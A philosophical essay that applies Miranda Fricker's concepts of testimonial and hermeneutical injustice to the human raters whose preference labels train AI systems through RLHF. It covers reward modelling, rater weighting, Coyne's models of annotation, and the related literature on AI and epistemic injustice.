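# Testimonial and hermeneutical injustice in the human feedback used to train AI values

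## The two kinds of epistemic injustice, and how human feedback shapes an AI's values

Epistemic injustice is a wrong done to a person as a knower, someone who has knowledge and passes it on. The philosopher Miranda Fricker (2007) describes two kinds in her book *Epistemic Injustice*. In testimonial injustice, a hearer gives a speaker less credibility than she deserves because of prejudice about her social identity. In hermeneutical, or interpretive, injustice, a person cannot understand or convey an important experience because her group has had too small a part in making the concepts that everyone shares.

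Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training AI systems, mainly the large language models behind chatbots. People called raters (also "annotators" or "labellers") compare a model's answers. A second model learns to predict their choices, and developers then train the first model to give answers that the second one scores highly. Many of the comparisons depend on judgements about what is offensive, what is harmful or what makes good advice, so raters' choices help determine the values that the finished system displays.

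Fricker developed her theory using cases in which one person speaks and another listens. Raters mostly click, and the AI system receives a pattern drawn from thousands of clicks. Whether this process can wrong raters as knowers, or wrong people who were never asked to rate, depends on the exact terms of the theory and on how the training works.

### Testimonial injustice

Fricker takes her main example from Harper Lee's novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*. Tom Robinson, a young black man in Alabama in 1935, stands trial for raping a white girl, Mayella Ewell. His lawyer, Atticus Finch, proves that whoever beat Mayella hit her mainly with the left fist, and Robinson's left arm has been useless since a machinery accident in his boyhood. Under cross-examination, Robinson says he used to do odd jobs for Mayella without pay because he felt sorry for her. This answer ruins his defence, because it is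 taboo in that town for a black man to pity a white woman, and the all-white jury convicts him.

On Fricker's reading, the jurors sincerely disbelieve Robinson, rather than convicting him while privately thinking him innocent. Their prejudice has distorted their judgement, and they fail in their duty to believe a man whose account the evidence supports. The gap between the credibility he deserves and the credibility he gets is a credibility deficit.

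Fricker counts a credibility deficit as a testimonial injustice only if it comes from something ethically bad in the hearer's judgement, and she proposes that this is prejudice. She imagines an ethicist who looks up a man online, finds him listed under medical sciences, and so gives little weight to his opinion on her specialism. He is also an ethicist, but works in a medical department. The hearer has underrated him, but her mistake is innocent and does him no testimonial injustice. Fricker holds to this even if the web search was hopelessly careless, because carelessness about facts does not insult anyone as a knower.

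Identity prejudice is prejudice for or against people because of some feature of their social identity, such as race, gender or class. A false generalisation alone does not amount to prejudice. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Injustice* gives Fricker's example of Solomon, a boy from a small rural community who grows up believing that women are poor abstract thinkers and never meets evidence to the contrary. His belief is false but not yet irrational. It becomes the culpable kind of prejudice Fricker has in mind when he studies beside able women at university and keeps the belief despite the evidence. Prejudice also doesn't have to be a belief, so a hearer with egalitarian opinions can still commit testimonial injustice. For example, a committed feminist may distrust women who run for office because images she has long since rejected still affect how she perceives them.

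Fricker also separates incidental cases of testimonial injustice from systematic ones. Referees at a science journal may hold a dogmatic prejudice against a certain research method and so underrate everyone who uses it. This is a testimonial injustice and can wreck a career, but it is incidental because the prejudice does not affect its victims outside their scientific work. Racial prejudice affects Robinson in work, law, politics and every other part of his life, so the injustice it causes is systematic. Fricker is mainly concerned with systematic cases, which she sums up as "identity-prejudicial credibility deficit".

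Fricker denies that testimonial injustice consists in getting less than a fair share of something scarce, because credibility is not generally finite. A hearer can usually believe one speaker without believing another any less, and her obligation is simply to match her trust to the evidence that the speaker is telling the truth. But when ten raters' answers to a question are combined into one label, giving one rater more weight leaves less for the others, so a complaint about weight is not automatically a complaint about credibility.

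For Fricker, testimonial injustice wrongs a speaker even if she loses nothing else. The capacity to give knowledge to others is bound up with the capacity to reason, and so with what gives human beings their worth. Discounting someone in that capacity because of who she is degrades her, and this is the primary harm. Robinson also loses his liberty and then his life, when prison guards shoot him. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists such losses among the secondary harms, along with the promotion a woman misses because colleagues doubt her judgement, and the gradual loss of confidence in one's own mind that repeated disbelief can bring. Being given too little credibility may even benefit the speaker. Fricker mentions the stuttering Claudius, who survived to become emperor of Rome because people took him for a fool and did not bother to murder him. If prejudice lay behind that judgement,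 her account implies that it wronged him even though it saved his life.

Some philosophers object that a speaker keeps her knowledge even if nobody believes her, so the injustice is real but not clearly epistemic. This objection has force against the idea that disbelief takes away a person's knowledge, but less against Fricker's claim, which is about a person's standing as a giver of knowledge. A speaker can lose that standing in an exchange and still keep her own beliefs.

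### Hermeneutical injustice

Fricker's best-known example of hermeneutical injustice is the real case of Carmita Wood, which Clanchy (2023) recounts in detail in *Transparency Politics and Its Limits*. In 1966 Wood, a black single mother of two, took a job in a nuclear physics laboratory at Cornell University. Five years later she became the lab's first female administrative assistant, a job that brought her into regular contact with a distinguished professor. He would brush against her breasts while reaching for papers, or stand where she could see him and jiggle his hand suggestively in his pocket. By 1974 the strain had given her chronic pain in one arm. The university did not grant her a transfer, and she resigned.

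Wood then applied for unemployment benefits, and an official at the New York Department of Labor asked why she had left. She could say only that her reasons were "personal". The department rejected her claim, then rejected her appeal. In 1975 she asked a former colleague, Lin Farley, and Farley's feminist consciousness-raising group for help, and every woman there recognised the experience as her own. They planned a public meeting about it and, because they needed a name for the experience to put on the announcement, settled on "sexual harassment".

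Clanchy uses a definition that Fricker published with Katharine Jenkins in 2017. A person suffers hermeneutical injustice when she tries to make a significant social experience intelligible, to herself or to someone else, and fails, and hermeneutical marginalisation is a significant cause of the failure. An experience is significant if the person has an interest in its being understood. Wood had such an interest because her income depended on the official's understanding. Clanchy points out that under a generous universal basic income, she would not have needed to explain herself to the department, and this particular injustice would not have arisen.

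Hermeneutical marginalisation is unequal participation in the practices that produce shared concepts. Demirtas explains in *Epistemic Injustice* that society in Wood's time partly excluded women from journalism, politics, universities and the law, the professions in which many public interpretations of life develop. The available interpretations therefore served Wood badly. People called unwanted propositions "flirting" and said that a woman who objected lacked a sense of humour. Wood could have told the official that the professor made her feel uncomfortable, but that description would have fitted the facts badly and been unlikely to win her benefits.

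Marginalisation makes such a failure unjust. A patient whose disease no doctor has yet identified also struggles to explain what is happening to her, but if that is only because medical knowledge is incomplete, she is unlucky. Women with postpartum depression were in a different position before doctors recognised the condition, because the neglect of their experience went together with women having little say in what counted as an illness. Fricker regards hermeneutical injustice as purely structural, with no perpetrator. The official who refused Wood's claim may have had no prejudice against her, whereas testimonial injustice always requires a prejudiced hearer.

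Two points in Fricker's account remain disputed. The first is that Wood could not fully make sense of her treatment even to herself. Clanchy reports that several later commentators find this hard to reconcile with her decision to seek out a feminist consciousness-raising group. Her inability to make the official understand is much less controversial. The distinction between understanding one's own treatment and making others understand it matters because a group may have adequate concepts while those with power keep using inadequate ones, which philosophers call contributory injustice. The second disputed point is that the victim must belong to the group whose marginalisation caused the failure, since Clanchy argues that some victims do not.

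The idea of epistemic injustice is older than the term. Clanchy cites Anna Julia Cooper, who in 1892 blamed white men's predominance in the world of thought for inaccurate and unfair accounts of black women's condition.

### From raters' choices to a trained model

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large collection of writing, and it picks up the abuse and prejudice in that writing. Human feedback comes afterwards. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) reduces the process to four steps: people rank outputs, someone combines the rankings, a reward model learns from them, and the reward model guides further training. In practice, developers make several more decisions.

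Developers begin by recruiting raters, often crowd-workers who do short tasks online for pay. They must decide how many raters they need, what qualifications to require, and whether the raters should represent a wider population. Then they write the annotation guidelines, which set out the instructions, definitions, categories and scales that raters must use. Common criteria are that answers should be helpful, honest and harmless. In *Helpful, harmless, honest?*, Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues (2025) criticise how loosely developers define these words, and quote an influential 2022 paper whose research team mostly let crowd-workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit.

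Next, the raters see pairs of outputs. Suppose a user has written that her husband's father is ill, that the family expects her to take him in, and that she does not want to. Answer A advises her to set limits and look into paid care. Answer B advises her to work out with the family how to share a duty that falls on all of them. Under the guidelines, raters choose the more helpful answer, and each choice is recorded as a preference comparison. Some designs let raters rank several answers or write free text, but a choice alone does not record the rater's reasons.

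The developers then check the quality of the labels. One method compares a rater's choices with "gold" labels that the designers supplied. Another measures inter-rater agreement, which is how often raters give the same label. Developers may drop raters who give too many unexpected answers and discard their labels.

When several raters judge the same pair, someone has to combine their choices. If eight out of ten chose A, the data can record either a win for A, which discards the two dissenting choices, or an 80 per cent share for A. When only one rater sees each pair, the choices are combined only when the reward model is trained on all of them together.

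The reward model assigns each output a single number, its score. The standard link between scores and choices is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, long before anyone applied it to chatbots:

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers, and exp is the exponential function. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the reward model's predicted probability that A wins is 1 / (1 + 0.37), or about 0.73. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same result, because only the difference between the scores matters.

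To fit the reward model, an algorithm runs the formula backwards, starting from the raters' known choices and adjusting the unknown scores until those choices are as probable as possible. For the answers about the ailing father-in-law, taken alone, the best fit to answer A's 80 per cent share puts its score above answer B's by the natural logarithm of 0.8/0.2, or about 1.39, because the formula returns 0.8 at that difference. The two scores do not record who preferred B, or why.

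In the last step, the AI system writes answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning adjusts the system's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model can score any text, including answers to questions no rater saw, so a modest number of judgements affects many answers that the raters never judged. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues note that in the 2017 experiments on games and robotics that popularised the method, people gave feedback on less than one per cent of the system's interactions with its environment. If raters prefer answers that put personal limits above family duty, the trained system may do the same in conversations about weddings, money or childcare.

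A newer method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), skips the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning, and uses the same formula to train the AI system directly on the comparisons. Because DPO still needs the comparisons, Coyne extends almost all of his analysis to it.

### AI feedback, and how much people still decide

Human comparisons are slow and expensive to collect, so developers have looked for substitutes. One is AI feedback, in which a model applies written principles or rubrics in place of a human rater. Developers give the model a prompt containing a description of the task, perhaps a few worked examples, and two candidate outputs. The prompt ends where the name of the better output should come next. The model fills in the name, its choice is added to the data as a comparison, and the rest of the process can stay the same.

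One prompt in Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a method from 2022, instructed the judging model to pick the less harmful response, the one more likely to come from a "wise, ethical, polite, and friendly person". Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues object that this equates harmlessness with having certain virtues, though people understand those virtues differently and the virtues can conflict. For example, a polite reply to a bigoted remark may not be the ethical one.

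The case for AI feedback rests on results that the same critics report. Anthropic's researchers found it competitive with human feedback, and a 2023 study estimated that ranking outputs with AI costs about a tenth of what human raters charge. Both findings are several model generations old. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues wrote in 2025 that developers often pursue alignment by having crowd-workers rank outputs, and Coyne in 2026 called human feedback the dominant technique for aligning a pre-trained model with human values. These scholars' judgements are good grounds for thinking that human comparisons still matter, but without counts of training data they don't show how large a part of the training those comparisons make up.

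AI feedback still depends on people, who write the principles and choose the judging model. If that model was trained on human comparisons, its judgments also reflect those raters' preferences. A rater replaced by a model can no longer suffer a credibility deficit in the task, but it is still an open question whose idea of politeness or harm the principles express.

### Where either wrong could enter

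Whether a group is marginalised depends on the setting. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy repeats Fricker's example of a middle-class woman, who may be marginalised as a woman in one context but not at all as a middle-class person in another. For human feedback, the setting is the rater pool and the guidelines the raters work under. The pool consists of the people whose labels reach the training data after recruitment, screening and removal. A group is marginalised relative to a pool if its members have less say than others in what the labels mean or which labels count.

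The number of raters from a group does not determine whether the group suffers epistemic injustice, or how serious the injustice is. If a developer recruits in Nairobi but has its guidelines written in California, Kenyans may be the majority of the pool and still have no say over its categories. If it recruits only in the United States, Kenyans have no part in the pool. A few corporate lawyers among a thousand raters would also be a small minority, and the other raters and the designers might hold lawyers in contempt. Any resulting testimonial injustice would be incidental in Fricker's sense, because lawyers do not meet that prejudice in court, at the bank and at the doctor's. The charge is more serious when a group's disadvantage in the pool continues one that it already bears outside it.

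Either kind of injustice could enter at three stages. When choosing raters, a developer may never approach a group, or may remove its members because their answers look unreliable. The annotation guidelines limit what raters can say, and may have no category for what some of them see in an output. Aggregation can then lose answers that raters did give by reducing them to a majority label or a single score. At each stage, a charge of testimonial injustice also assumes that raters are telling someone something when they give a rating. This is far from obvious, because a rater's role, in Coyne's terms, may be to extend the designers' own judgement, to supply evidence, or to exercise some authority over how the system behaves.

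## Whether a rater's label is testimony

Testimonial injustice requires a speaker, a hearer and something the speaker tells the hearer. Tom Robinson's trial has all three. But a rater who clicks "A is better" doesn't utter a sentence, and the people who designed the task may never look at her answer.

Testimony doesn't require speech. A witness at a police line-up who points to the fourth man tells the officers that he is the one she saw. Her gesture means this because of what they asked her, whereas pointing to a loaf in a bakery would only be an order. A rater's click also takes its meaning from the question it answers, so whether it counts as testimony depends on what the developer has asked the rater to do.

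### Three jobs a rater may have

Coyne distinguishes three such jobs, which he calls models of annotation. On the extension model, raters apply the designers' beliefs or preferences to cases the designers have no time to judge. A typical question is "Which best fits company policy?", and the rater should answer as she thinks the designers would. If they later decide she got a case wrong, they have no reason to defer to her, because she was only trying to predict their answer. Coyne's clearest example is InstructGPT, a model OpenAI trained with human feedback in 2022. OpenAI's researchers wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences", and they answered raters' questions about borderline cases in a shared chat room.

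On the evidence model, raters' judgments are independent evidence, and designers who ignore them are irrational. When the evidence concerns a fact, such as whether the system has given the correct dose of a medicine, designers should look for raters with the relevant knowledge or experience. The evidence may also concern a community's views, such as whether people there find it offensive to repeat the swear words in a popular song. A rater can supply this kind of evidence because she is good at detecting what other people think, or because she is one member of a representative sample, like a respondent in a poll.

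On the authority model, raters give designers a reason to act without first giving them a reason to believe anything. Coyne compares such raters to a "mini-legislature". If they decide that a system should stay out of a political controversy, their decision counts because of whom they represent, even if the designers think it mistaken. A lone rater has no such authority, but Coyne thinks a group can acquire it if its members are a random or representative selection of the population and the developer consents to be bound by them. He argues that they can have this authority even over the company that hires and instructs them, since governments create agencies that work at arm's length and sometimes supervise the governments that created them.

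Overruling a rater means something different on each model. On the extension model, designers who overrule her are correcting a copy of their own judgment. She has no complaint about her credibility, since nobody asked what she herself thought. On the evidence model, they may be trusting her less than she deserves, which would be a credibility deficit. On the authority model, they override a decision in which she had a right to share. This is a political wrong, like throwing away a ballot, which is unjust to the voter even if the official doesn't doubt her word and agrees with all her choices. Coyne's discussion fits this division, since he raises epistemic injustice under evidence, where he warns that groups may suffer it if they are excluded from a community's judgments about objective facts.

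It is often hard to tell which job a rater has, because many developers mix the models, and Coyne argues that some of the mixtures are incoherent. Extension can't be combined with authority, because a developer that selects raters for agreeing with it, and corrects them when they don't, destroys the independence on which their authority would rest. Extension usually conflicts with evidence too, because the raters would be aiming at two different standards. The exception is a designer who wants the system to follow the facts or the community's view. He has reason to pick raters who are good at finding these out, whether or not they are good at imitating him. Evidence and authority are easier to combine. A jury's verdict, for example, may deserve respect both because juries tend to find the truth and because their members are chosen at random.

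OpenAI's 2022 project shows a mild form of the problem. Its raters were standing in for the researchers, but applicants also had to assess how well they could recognise sensitive speech about different groups, which suggests that the researchers wanted knowledge they did not have. OpenAI told raters to make sure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", but not by whose standard. One rater might apply company policy, another her own view, and a third the view of her neighbours. Coyne suspects that such vagueness partly explains why raters so often disagree.

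He is more worried about what he calls misattribution, where a developer advertises that it defers to experts or to the public but keeps much of the control. Responsibility for harmful outputs then appears to pass to the raters, though the developer retains most of it. Misattribution also matters to a rater whose labels the developer has discounted, because a developer that tells the public its system is the product of many people's independent judgment can't then tell her that it only ever wanted her to reproduce the developer's own judgment.

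### The argument for testimonial injustice

The argument that discounting a rater's label can be a testimonial injustice has five premises:

1. The label conveys a judgment that the rater has made.
2. The rater is well placed to make it.
3. The label gets less weight than it deserves.
4. The shortfall tracks the rater's social identity.
5. Prejudice, or some structural equivalent of prejudice, explains the shortfall.

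If all five premises are true, the rater has suffered what Fricker calls an identity-prejudicial credibility deficit, or something close to it. The argument is not that this happens often. Each premise has to be shown for a particular task and group of raters, and each faces an objection.

### Whether a preference conveys a judgment

According to one objection, a rater who prefers one output to another is like someone who picks chocolate ice cream over vanilla. Neither has claimed anything true or false, so there is nothing for anyone to disbelieve. Coyne partly agrees. He writes that if the instructions simply ask raters which output they prefer, the task need not be a request for evidence.

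The objection succeeds for some tasks, but many guidelines ask which answer is more helpful or less harmful, and a rater can be wrong about that. If she rejects a reply about medication because she thinks it would endanger a patient, her label conveys a belief about harm as well as a preference. Even "I prefer A" reports a fact about the speaker, which a hearer can refuse to believe. In *Epistemic Injustice and Data Science Technologies*, Symons and Alvarado (2022) give an example of such disbelief from the television comedy *Everybody Hates Chris*. When Chris, a black teenager at a mostly white school, tells his teacher that he lives with both his parents and that they own their home, she replies "Sure you do" because she doesn't believe him.

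The philosopher Edward Craig's distinction between an informant and a source of information provides a more exact test. An informant tells an inquirer something, while a source of information is anything from which the inquirer can work something out. People can be either, but objects can only be sources of information. In an example Fricker uses, a guest arrives bedraggled and shaking her umbrella. She is a source of information if her host infers from this that it has been raining, and an informant if she tells him that it is pouring outside.

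Craig arrives at the distinction through an imaginary history of the concept of knowledge, which *Varieties of testimonial injustice* retells. The members of a very simple community have no word for knowledge, but they need true beliefs about their surroundings. They can get some by looking for themselves, but they depend on people better placed to find out for others, so they need a way to pick out good informants. Craig thinks the concept of knowledge developed to meet this need. A good informant believes what she tells the inquirer, is right about it, and has some feature that lets the inquirer recognise her as trustworthy. She also understands what the inquirer wants to know and cooperates with him. Someone who lacks the belief is at best a source of information.

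A rater reads the two answers about the ailing father-in-law, understands that the developer wants to know which is more helpful, and chooses B because she believes it is more helpful. She is acting as an informant. A rater who clicks at random is not an informant, and neither is a user whose eye movements a camera records while she reads. On the extension model, the rater may think B is better and still choose A because she believes the designers would. She is then an informant about the designers' taste, but has told them nothing about what she finds helpful.

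Fricker uses the distinction between informants and sources of information to explain what is wrong with testimonial injustice. The hearer treats a speaker who is capable of being an informant as a mere source of information, much as he would treat an object. This is epistemic objectification. RLHF doesn't objectify raters merely because the calculation that fits a reward model would run the same way if trained animals had produced the labels. The same is true of opinion polls, and of raters from the most powerful groups in society. Counting people's answers doesn't deny that they are informants. A census office, for example, counts answers because it takes people's word about who lives in their homes.

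The charge of objectification is stronger when a developer treats its raters unequally. For example, it might check whether the guidelines are wrong when one group of raters disagrees with them, but take another group's disagreement as a sign that those raters are unreliable. It would then be treating the first group as informants and the second as faulty instruments.

Crawford's *Testimonial Injustice and Mutual Recognition* locates the wrong in a failure of interpersonal justifiability rather than in objectification. She takes this idea from T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, which bases morality on what people can justify to one another. Her account suits raters fairly well because it does not require anyone to see them as things. The test is whether the developer could justify its rule to the people whose labels it discounts. It could justify discounting a rater's labels because the rater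 clicked at random, but could justify doing so because the rater disagreed with it only if the rater had taken a job that consisted of agreeing.

### What the rater knows and how much weight she deserves

Whether a rater is well placed to judge depends on the question. Coyne draws on standpoint epistemology, which connects what people can know with their social position and holds that often only people in the relevant position can anticipate how a decision will harm them. A wheelchair user, for example, may notice at once that a set of travel directions would leave her at the bottom of a staircase. But using a wheelchair gives her no special insight into the dose of an antibiotic, and another wheelchair user may miss the staircase. Belonging to a marginalised group is a reason to expect certain kinds of knowledge, but it does not guarantee them.

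One objection to this premise is that a designer may hire people to copy his own taste. Coyne accepts this for matters of style, such as whether a chatbot should sound excited or neutral. The designer owns the product, has a reputation to protect, and owes nobody else a say in its style. Nobody knows his taste better than he does, so he does a rater no injustice by correcting a label, just as a painter does an apprentice no injustice by correcting the apprentice's brushwork.

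The defence does not cover every question developers ask raters. If developers want to know what people in Lagos find offensive, they cannot find out by consulting their own taste, and a rater from Lagos who disagrees with them may well be right. If they decided to disregard what people in Lagos find offensive and train the system on their own sense of offence, they would avoid the charge of testimonial injustice, which concerns credibility, but they would have to answer for using their power to impose that standard on users who do not share it.

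The next premise is that the label gets less weight than it deserves. For questions with a right answer, statistics can make precise Fricker's standard that credibility should match the evidence. Suppose that there are two possible answers, that raters judge independently, and that a given rater is right with probability p whichever answer is correct. When neither answer is more likely at the outset, the most accurate way to combine the raters' answers is to give each rater this weight:

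weight = ln(p / (1 − p))

A rater who is right 80 per cent of the time gets a weight of 1.39, and one who is right 60 per cent of the time gets 0.41. A rater who is right half the time gets zero, because her answers are no more accurate than a coin toss. Giving a less accurate rater a lower weight is not an injustice by Fricker's standard, because the evidence supports it.

But developers don't know p and have to estimate it, for example from how often the rater agrees with the designers' gold labels. Suppose a rater answers 80 out of 100 test questions correctly, and the gold labels are wrong on 20 of those 80 and right on all the others. She agrees with the gold labels only 60 times, so her estimated accuracy is 60 per cent and her weight is 0.41, less than a third of what her true accuracy would give her. Her weight is too low because of errors in the gold labels, which the people who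 wrote them are unlikely to notice.

The calculation does not apply to evidence about a community's views. A rater who sincerely reports her own reaction cannot get it wrong in the way she can get a dose wrong, and in a representative sample each person's reaction should count in proportion to the share of the community she represents. *Credibility and the Distribution of Epistemic Goods* (2018) argues that matching credibility to evidence cannot rule out two further kinds of testimonial injustice, distributive and normative. If so, a developer could weight every rater by her record and still treat some of them unjustly. The argument about labels doesn't depend on this, because the rater with the faulty gold labels receives too little credibility even by Fricker's less demanding standard.

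### Prejudice without a prejudiced person

Random errors in the gold labels would waste information without disadvantaging any particular group. But if the errors are concentrated on, say, remarks about Islam, and Muslim raters are the ones who label those remarks correctly, then the shortfall in the weight raters get tracks social identity. A developer can investigate whether this happens by comparing the weight that different groups deserve with the weight they get.

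Even a clear pattern does not settle whether prejudice explains it. Fricker's account requires a prejudiced hearer, and the objection is that a statistical procedure cannot be one, because it has no beliefs about Muslims and may receive no information about anyone's religion. This objection is sometimes easy to answer, because people choose the procedure. A manager who assumes that workers in poor countries are careless and sets a stricter test for them is a prejudiced hearer in the ordinary sense, even though he decides in advance how far to believe them. The objection is harder to answer when nobody involved is prejudiced.

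In *Epistemic Justice as a Virtue of Social Institutions* (2012), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson makes the best-known argument for counting the hard case. She holds that individual virtue is not enough, and that the systems a society uses to gather and assess testimony must also be just. Christman (2012), in *Comments on Elizabeth Anderson, "Epistemic Justice as a Virtue of Social Institutions"*, explains that Anderson separates transactional injustice, which people commit in their dealings with one another, from structural injustice, which arises at the level of institutions. Anderson identifies three ways whole groups can end up with credibility deficits even though the individuals involved may be innocent.

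Social groups can have unequal access to the markers of credibility. It may be reasonable to treat education as a sign that someone knows what she is talking about. But if a society denies some groups a decent education, that sign will count against them even if every hearer applies it fairly. Raters could face the same problem in an entrance test that relies on polished written English. Craig's good informant needs a feature by which inquirers can recognise her, but a person may have the knowledge without the schooling that supplies that feature.

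Ethnocentrism, or favouring one's own group, is another cause. It can be malicious, but it can also serve useful social purposes. Christman notes that racial segregation may turn otherwise innocent habits of trust into a serious disadvantage for people outside the group. Anderson's remaining cause is "shared reality bias", the tendency of people who interact often to converge on the same view. A design team that discusses hard cases every day may come to agree on what "harmless" means, and take its own agreement as a sign that the answer is obvious. Asking each member to be more open-minded is unlikely to help much, because none of them sees anything to correct. Anderson's remedy is integration, so that different kinds of people and institutions take part in the same inquiry.

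Fricker had already described power that no one in particular exercises, as when a group is excluded from the democratic process although no person or agency is excluding it. In a keynote abstract for the University of Bristol's *Understanding Epistemic Injustice*, she says that the idea of testimonial injustice, once exclusively transactional, has since expanded to include a structural form, and she credits Anderson with the change. So a defender of the raters can appeal to structural testimonial injustice without going beyond what Fricker herself would now discuss.

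However, this expansion could erase the distinction Fricker used prejudice to draw between the injustice done to Robinson and the innocent mistake about the ethicist who worked in a medical department. The distinction disappears if any pattern of low credibility counts as structural injustice, but requiring the pattern to come from some wider injustice preserves it. Low credibility caused by an entrance test that penalises people whom a society refused to educate would then count as structural injustice, while low credibility caused by a misleading staff directory would not.

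The structural case would be closer to Fricker's idea of prejudice if the institution also resisted evidence. Solomon's false belief about women became culpable when he kept it despite the evidence. A developer may similarly adopt a test in good faith, learn that it wrongly marks down a group of raters, and keep using it because changing it would be inconvenient. This can happen even if the developer employs no bigots.

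### What philosophers have said about AI systems

Philosophers who apply these ideas to AI have written mostly about the people AI systems judge. Symons and Alvarado discuss Glenn Rodriguez, a prisoner in New York with an excellent record of rehabilitation. The parole board refused to release him, citing his score from COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts reoffending. Rodriguez compared his questionnaire with those of other inmates and identified one question that seemed to have far too much influence on the result. His supervisor agreed and wrote to the prison system asking for a new assessment, but the letter had no effect. Symons and Alvarado treat Rodriguez's case as mainly one of hermeneutical injustice, since trade secrecy kept him from understanding what had happened to him. The supervisor's testimonial standing was harmed, because the authorities found an algorithm more credible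 than someone who knew the prisoner.

Symons and Alvarado's clearest case of testimonial injustice is imaginary. A dean has to decide whether to make an offer to keep an art historian whom another university wants to hire. The head of her department says that losing her would do real damage, but the dean believes analytics software that predicts no effect on the university's reputation. The software relies heavily on recent citations, whereas art historians also value exhibition catalogues, which indexing services often miss. Symons and Alvarado ask what would happen if a consultant who knew nothing about art history replaced the software, using a checklist and a calculator. It would be plainly wrong for the dean to believe the consultant over the head of department, and they conclude that believing the software is also a testimonial injustice, though a mild one.

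The head of department's statement is an expert comparison of value, so the example supports the view that an evaluative label can be testimony. It supports the claim about prejudice less well, because the dean's mistake comes from trusting software too much and his subordinates too little, and neither attitude need involve prejudice about race, class or gender. In Fricker's terms, he looks more like the careless hearer who misread the ethicist's web page. Symons and Alvarado reach their verdict by giving low rank in a workplace the role that Fricker gives social identity.

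Hull (2023), in *Dirty data labeled dirt cheap*, makes the stronger claim that some AI systems themselves "commit testimonial injustice". Systems for deciding which defendants to detain before trial predict some measurable quantity, which Hull argues is an inaccurate and unjust proxy for what they are meant to measure. He makes the same charge against systems that judge people's character from their faces. The researchers behind one such system, which was supposed to pick out criminals from photographs, later pointed out that a person it flagged had only a 4.39 per cent chance of breaking the law. Hull thinks this makes matters worse, because a probability of about 4 per cent would outweigh almost anything the person could say in their own defence.

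A reward model's score is also a proxy, for helpfulness or harmlessness, so part of Hull's argument applies. But the systems he discusses set a prediction about someone against that person's own word. A rater's label helps to build the proxy, so the complaint has to be that the label had too little influence on it. In *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI*, Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed (2024) study what happens after training. They call generative AI an "unwitting perpetrator" of social biases, and point out that the harm depends on people giving the algorithm too much credibility. The victims they describe are mainly the people whom the outputs misrepresent, most of whom will never have rated anything.

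*A taxonomy of epistemic injustice in the context of AI* (Mollema, 2025) discusses raters directly. Mollema counts anything that wrongs someone in her capacity as a knower as an epistemic injustice, and allows that it can hold between classes of people as well as between individuals. His examples of one category, "epistemic labor invalidation", include the data labelling and human feedback that companies outsource to the global South. Raters there correct classifications and judge whether outputs are true and clear. Mollema objects that this intellectual work is hidden in the finished product and that the workers don't get due credit for it.

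Mollema's complaint does not depend on a credibility deficit, because a developer could trust every label completely and still fail to acknowledge the people who supplied them. His complaint can therefore hold even on the extension model, where the argument for testimonial injustice fails. He also says that algorithms do not cause this wrong. None of these philosophers shows that software can be a prejudiced hearer in Fricker's sense, but the argument about raters requires only that a developer relies on a procedure and is answerable for how it treats people's judgments.

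### The deflationary view

A sceptic can accept nearly all the facts so far but deny that they call for a theory of injustice. On this deflationary view, a developer that gives some raters too little weight has made an ordinary error of sampling or design. Symons and Alvarado report a version of this view from technologists, who point out that "bias" in machine learning is a technical term for a neutral source of error. It means that an algorithm's assumptions make it miss patterns in the data. The technologists add that if the data are prejudiced, whoever collected them is at fault.

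The view is strongest when the complaint is about an error that a developer can measure and correct. Suppose a developer wants to know what share of its users find a certain joke offensive. A religious minority makes up 20 per cent of users, and 70 per cent of its members are offended, compared with 20 per cent of everyone else. The true figure is 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.2, or 30 per cent. If the minority supplies only 5 per cent of the raters, the developer will get 0.05 × 0.7 + 0.95 × 0.2, or 22.5 per cent. Counting each minority rater's label nearly five times as heavily as anyone else's removes the error on average. The calculation doesn't depend on which group is under-represented, and would be the same for left-handed people.

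The sceptic might add that developers can use the statistical description to decide what to do, whereas a charge of injustice starts an argument about motives that nobody can settle. It is also hard to say who the victim is, and the statistical description doesn't require an answer. One label among many thousands makes almost no difference to the finished system, and the rater will probably never learn what happened to hers. Members of the minority who were never hired as raters told the developer nothing, so nobody has disbelieved them.

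This description is right in many cases. A developer that wanted a representative sample, drew a poor one by accident and corrected it has insulted nobody. But an error can also be an injustice. The jurors who convicted Robinson failed to weigh the evidence properly, and their error was an injustice because it came from prejudice. Symons and Alvarado answer the technologists by comparing an algorithm to a loaded gun, which is harmless by itself but changes the harm people do when someone brings it into a bar fight. An algorithm that sorts stars harmlessly may do serious harm in a criminal court.

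A deeper problem for the deflationary view is that error is measured against a true value, which the arithmetic cannot supply. In the example of the joke, the developer wanted the opinion of all its users, so the true value was clear. But when the designers' gold labels serve as the true value, a group that correctly disagrees with them will look inaccurate in the statistics, and dropping that group will raise the measured quality of the data. The sceptic can reply that the gold labels were themselves a design error. That is true, but to discover the error, somebody had to treat the raters' disagreement as possible evidence against the labels, which means treating the raters as informants. If a developer does this for some groups but refuses to do it for others because of who they are, it makes a mistake that better sampling won't correct.

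## Stated preferences discounted as irrational

A hearer can believe that a speaker wants what she says she wants, yet discount her preference on the ground that she has no good reason for it. For example, a visitor might tell a contented prisoner that he has merely got used to his cell. The visitor accepts that the prisoner is content but denies that this shows his life is going well.

Philosophers call a preference like the prisoner's adaptive, meaning that he formed it or scaled it back to fit bad circumstances. Engineers who train AI systems on human choices also set sincere preferences aside when they treat a rater's disagreement with a shared standard as a mistake. Both practices can be useful, since people do talk themselves into preferences and raters do click on the wrong answer. But both also make it easy for a hearer to dismiss anyone who disagrees with him.

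### Contentment under deprivation

In Aesop's fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are too sour for foxes. The social theorist Jon Elster made the fox the standard model of adaptive preference in *Sour Grapes* (1983). Begon (2015) explains in *What are Adaptive Preferences?* that such accounts locate the fault in how the preference formed. The fox's taste changed without his noticing, because of the grapes' height rather than their flavour. If he had admitted that he couldn't reach them and deliberately learned to like sweeter fruit lower down, his new preference would not count as adaptive, although it would fit his circumstances just as well.

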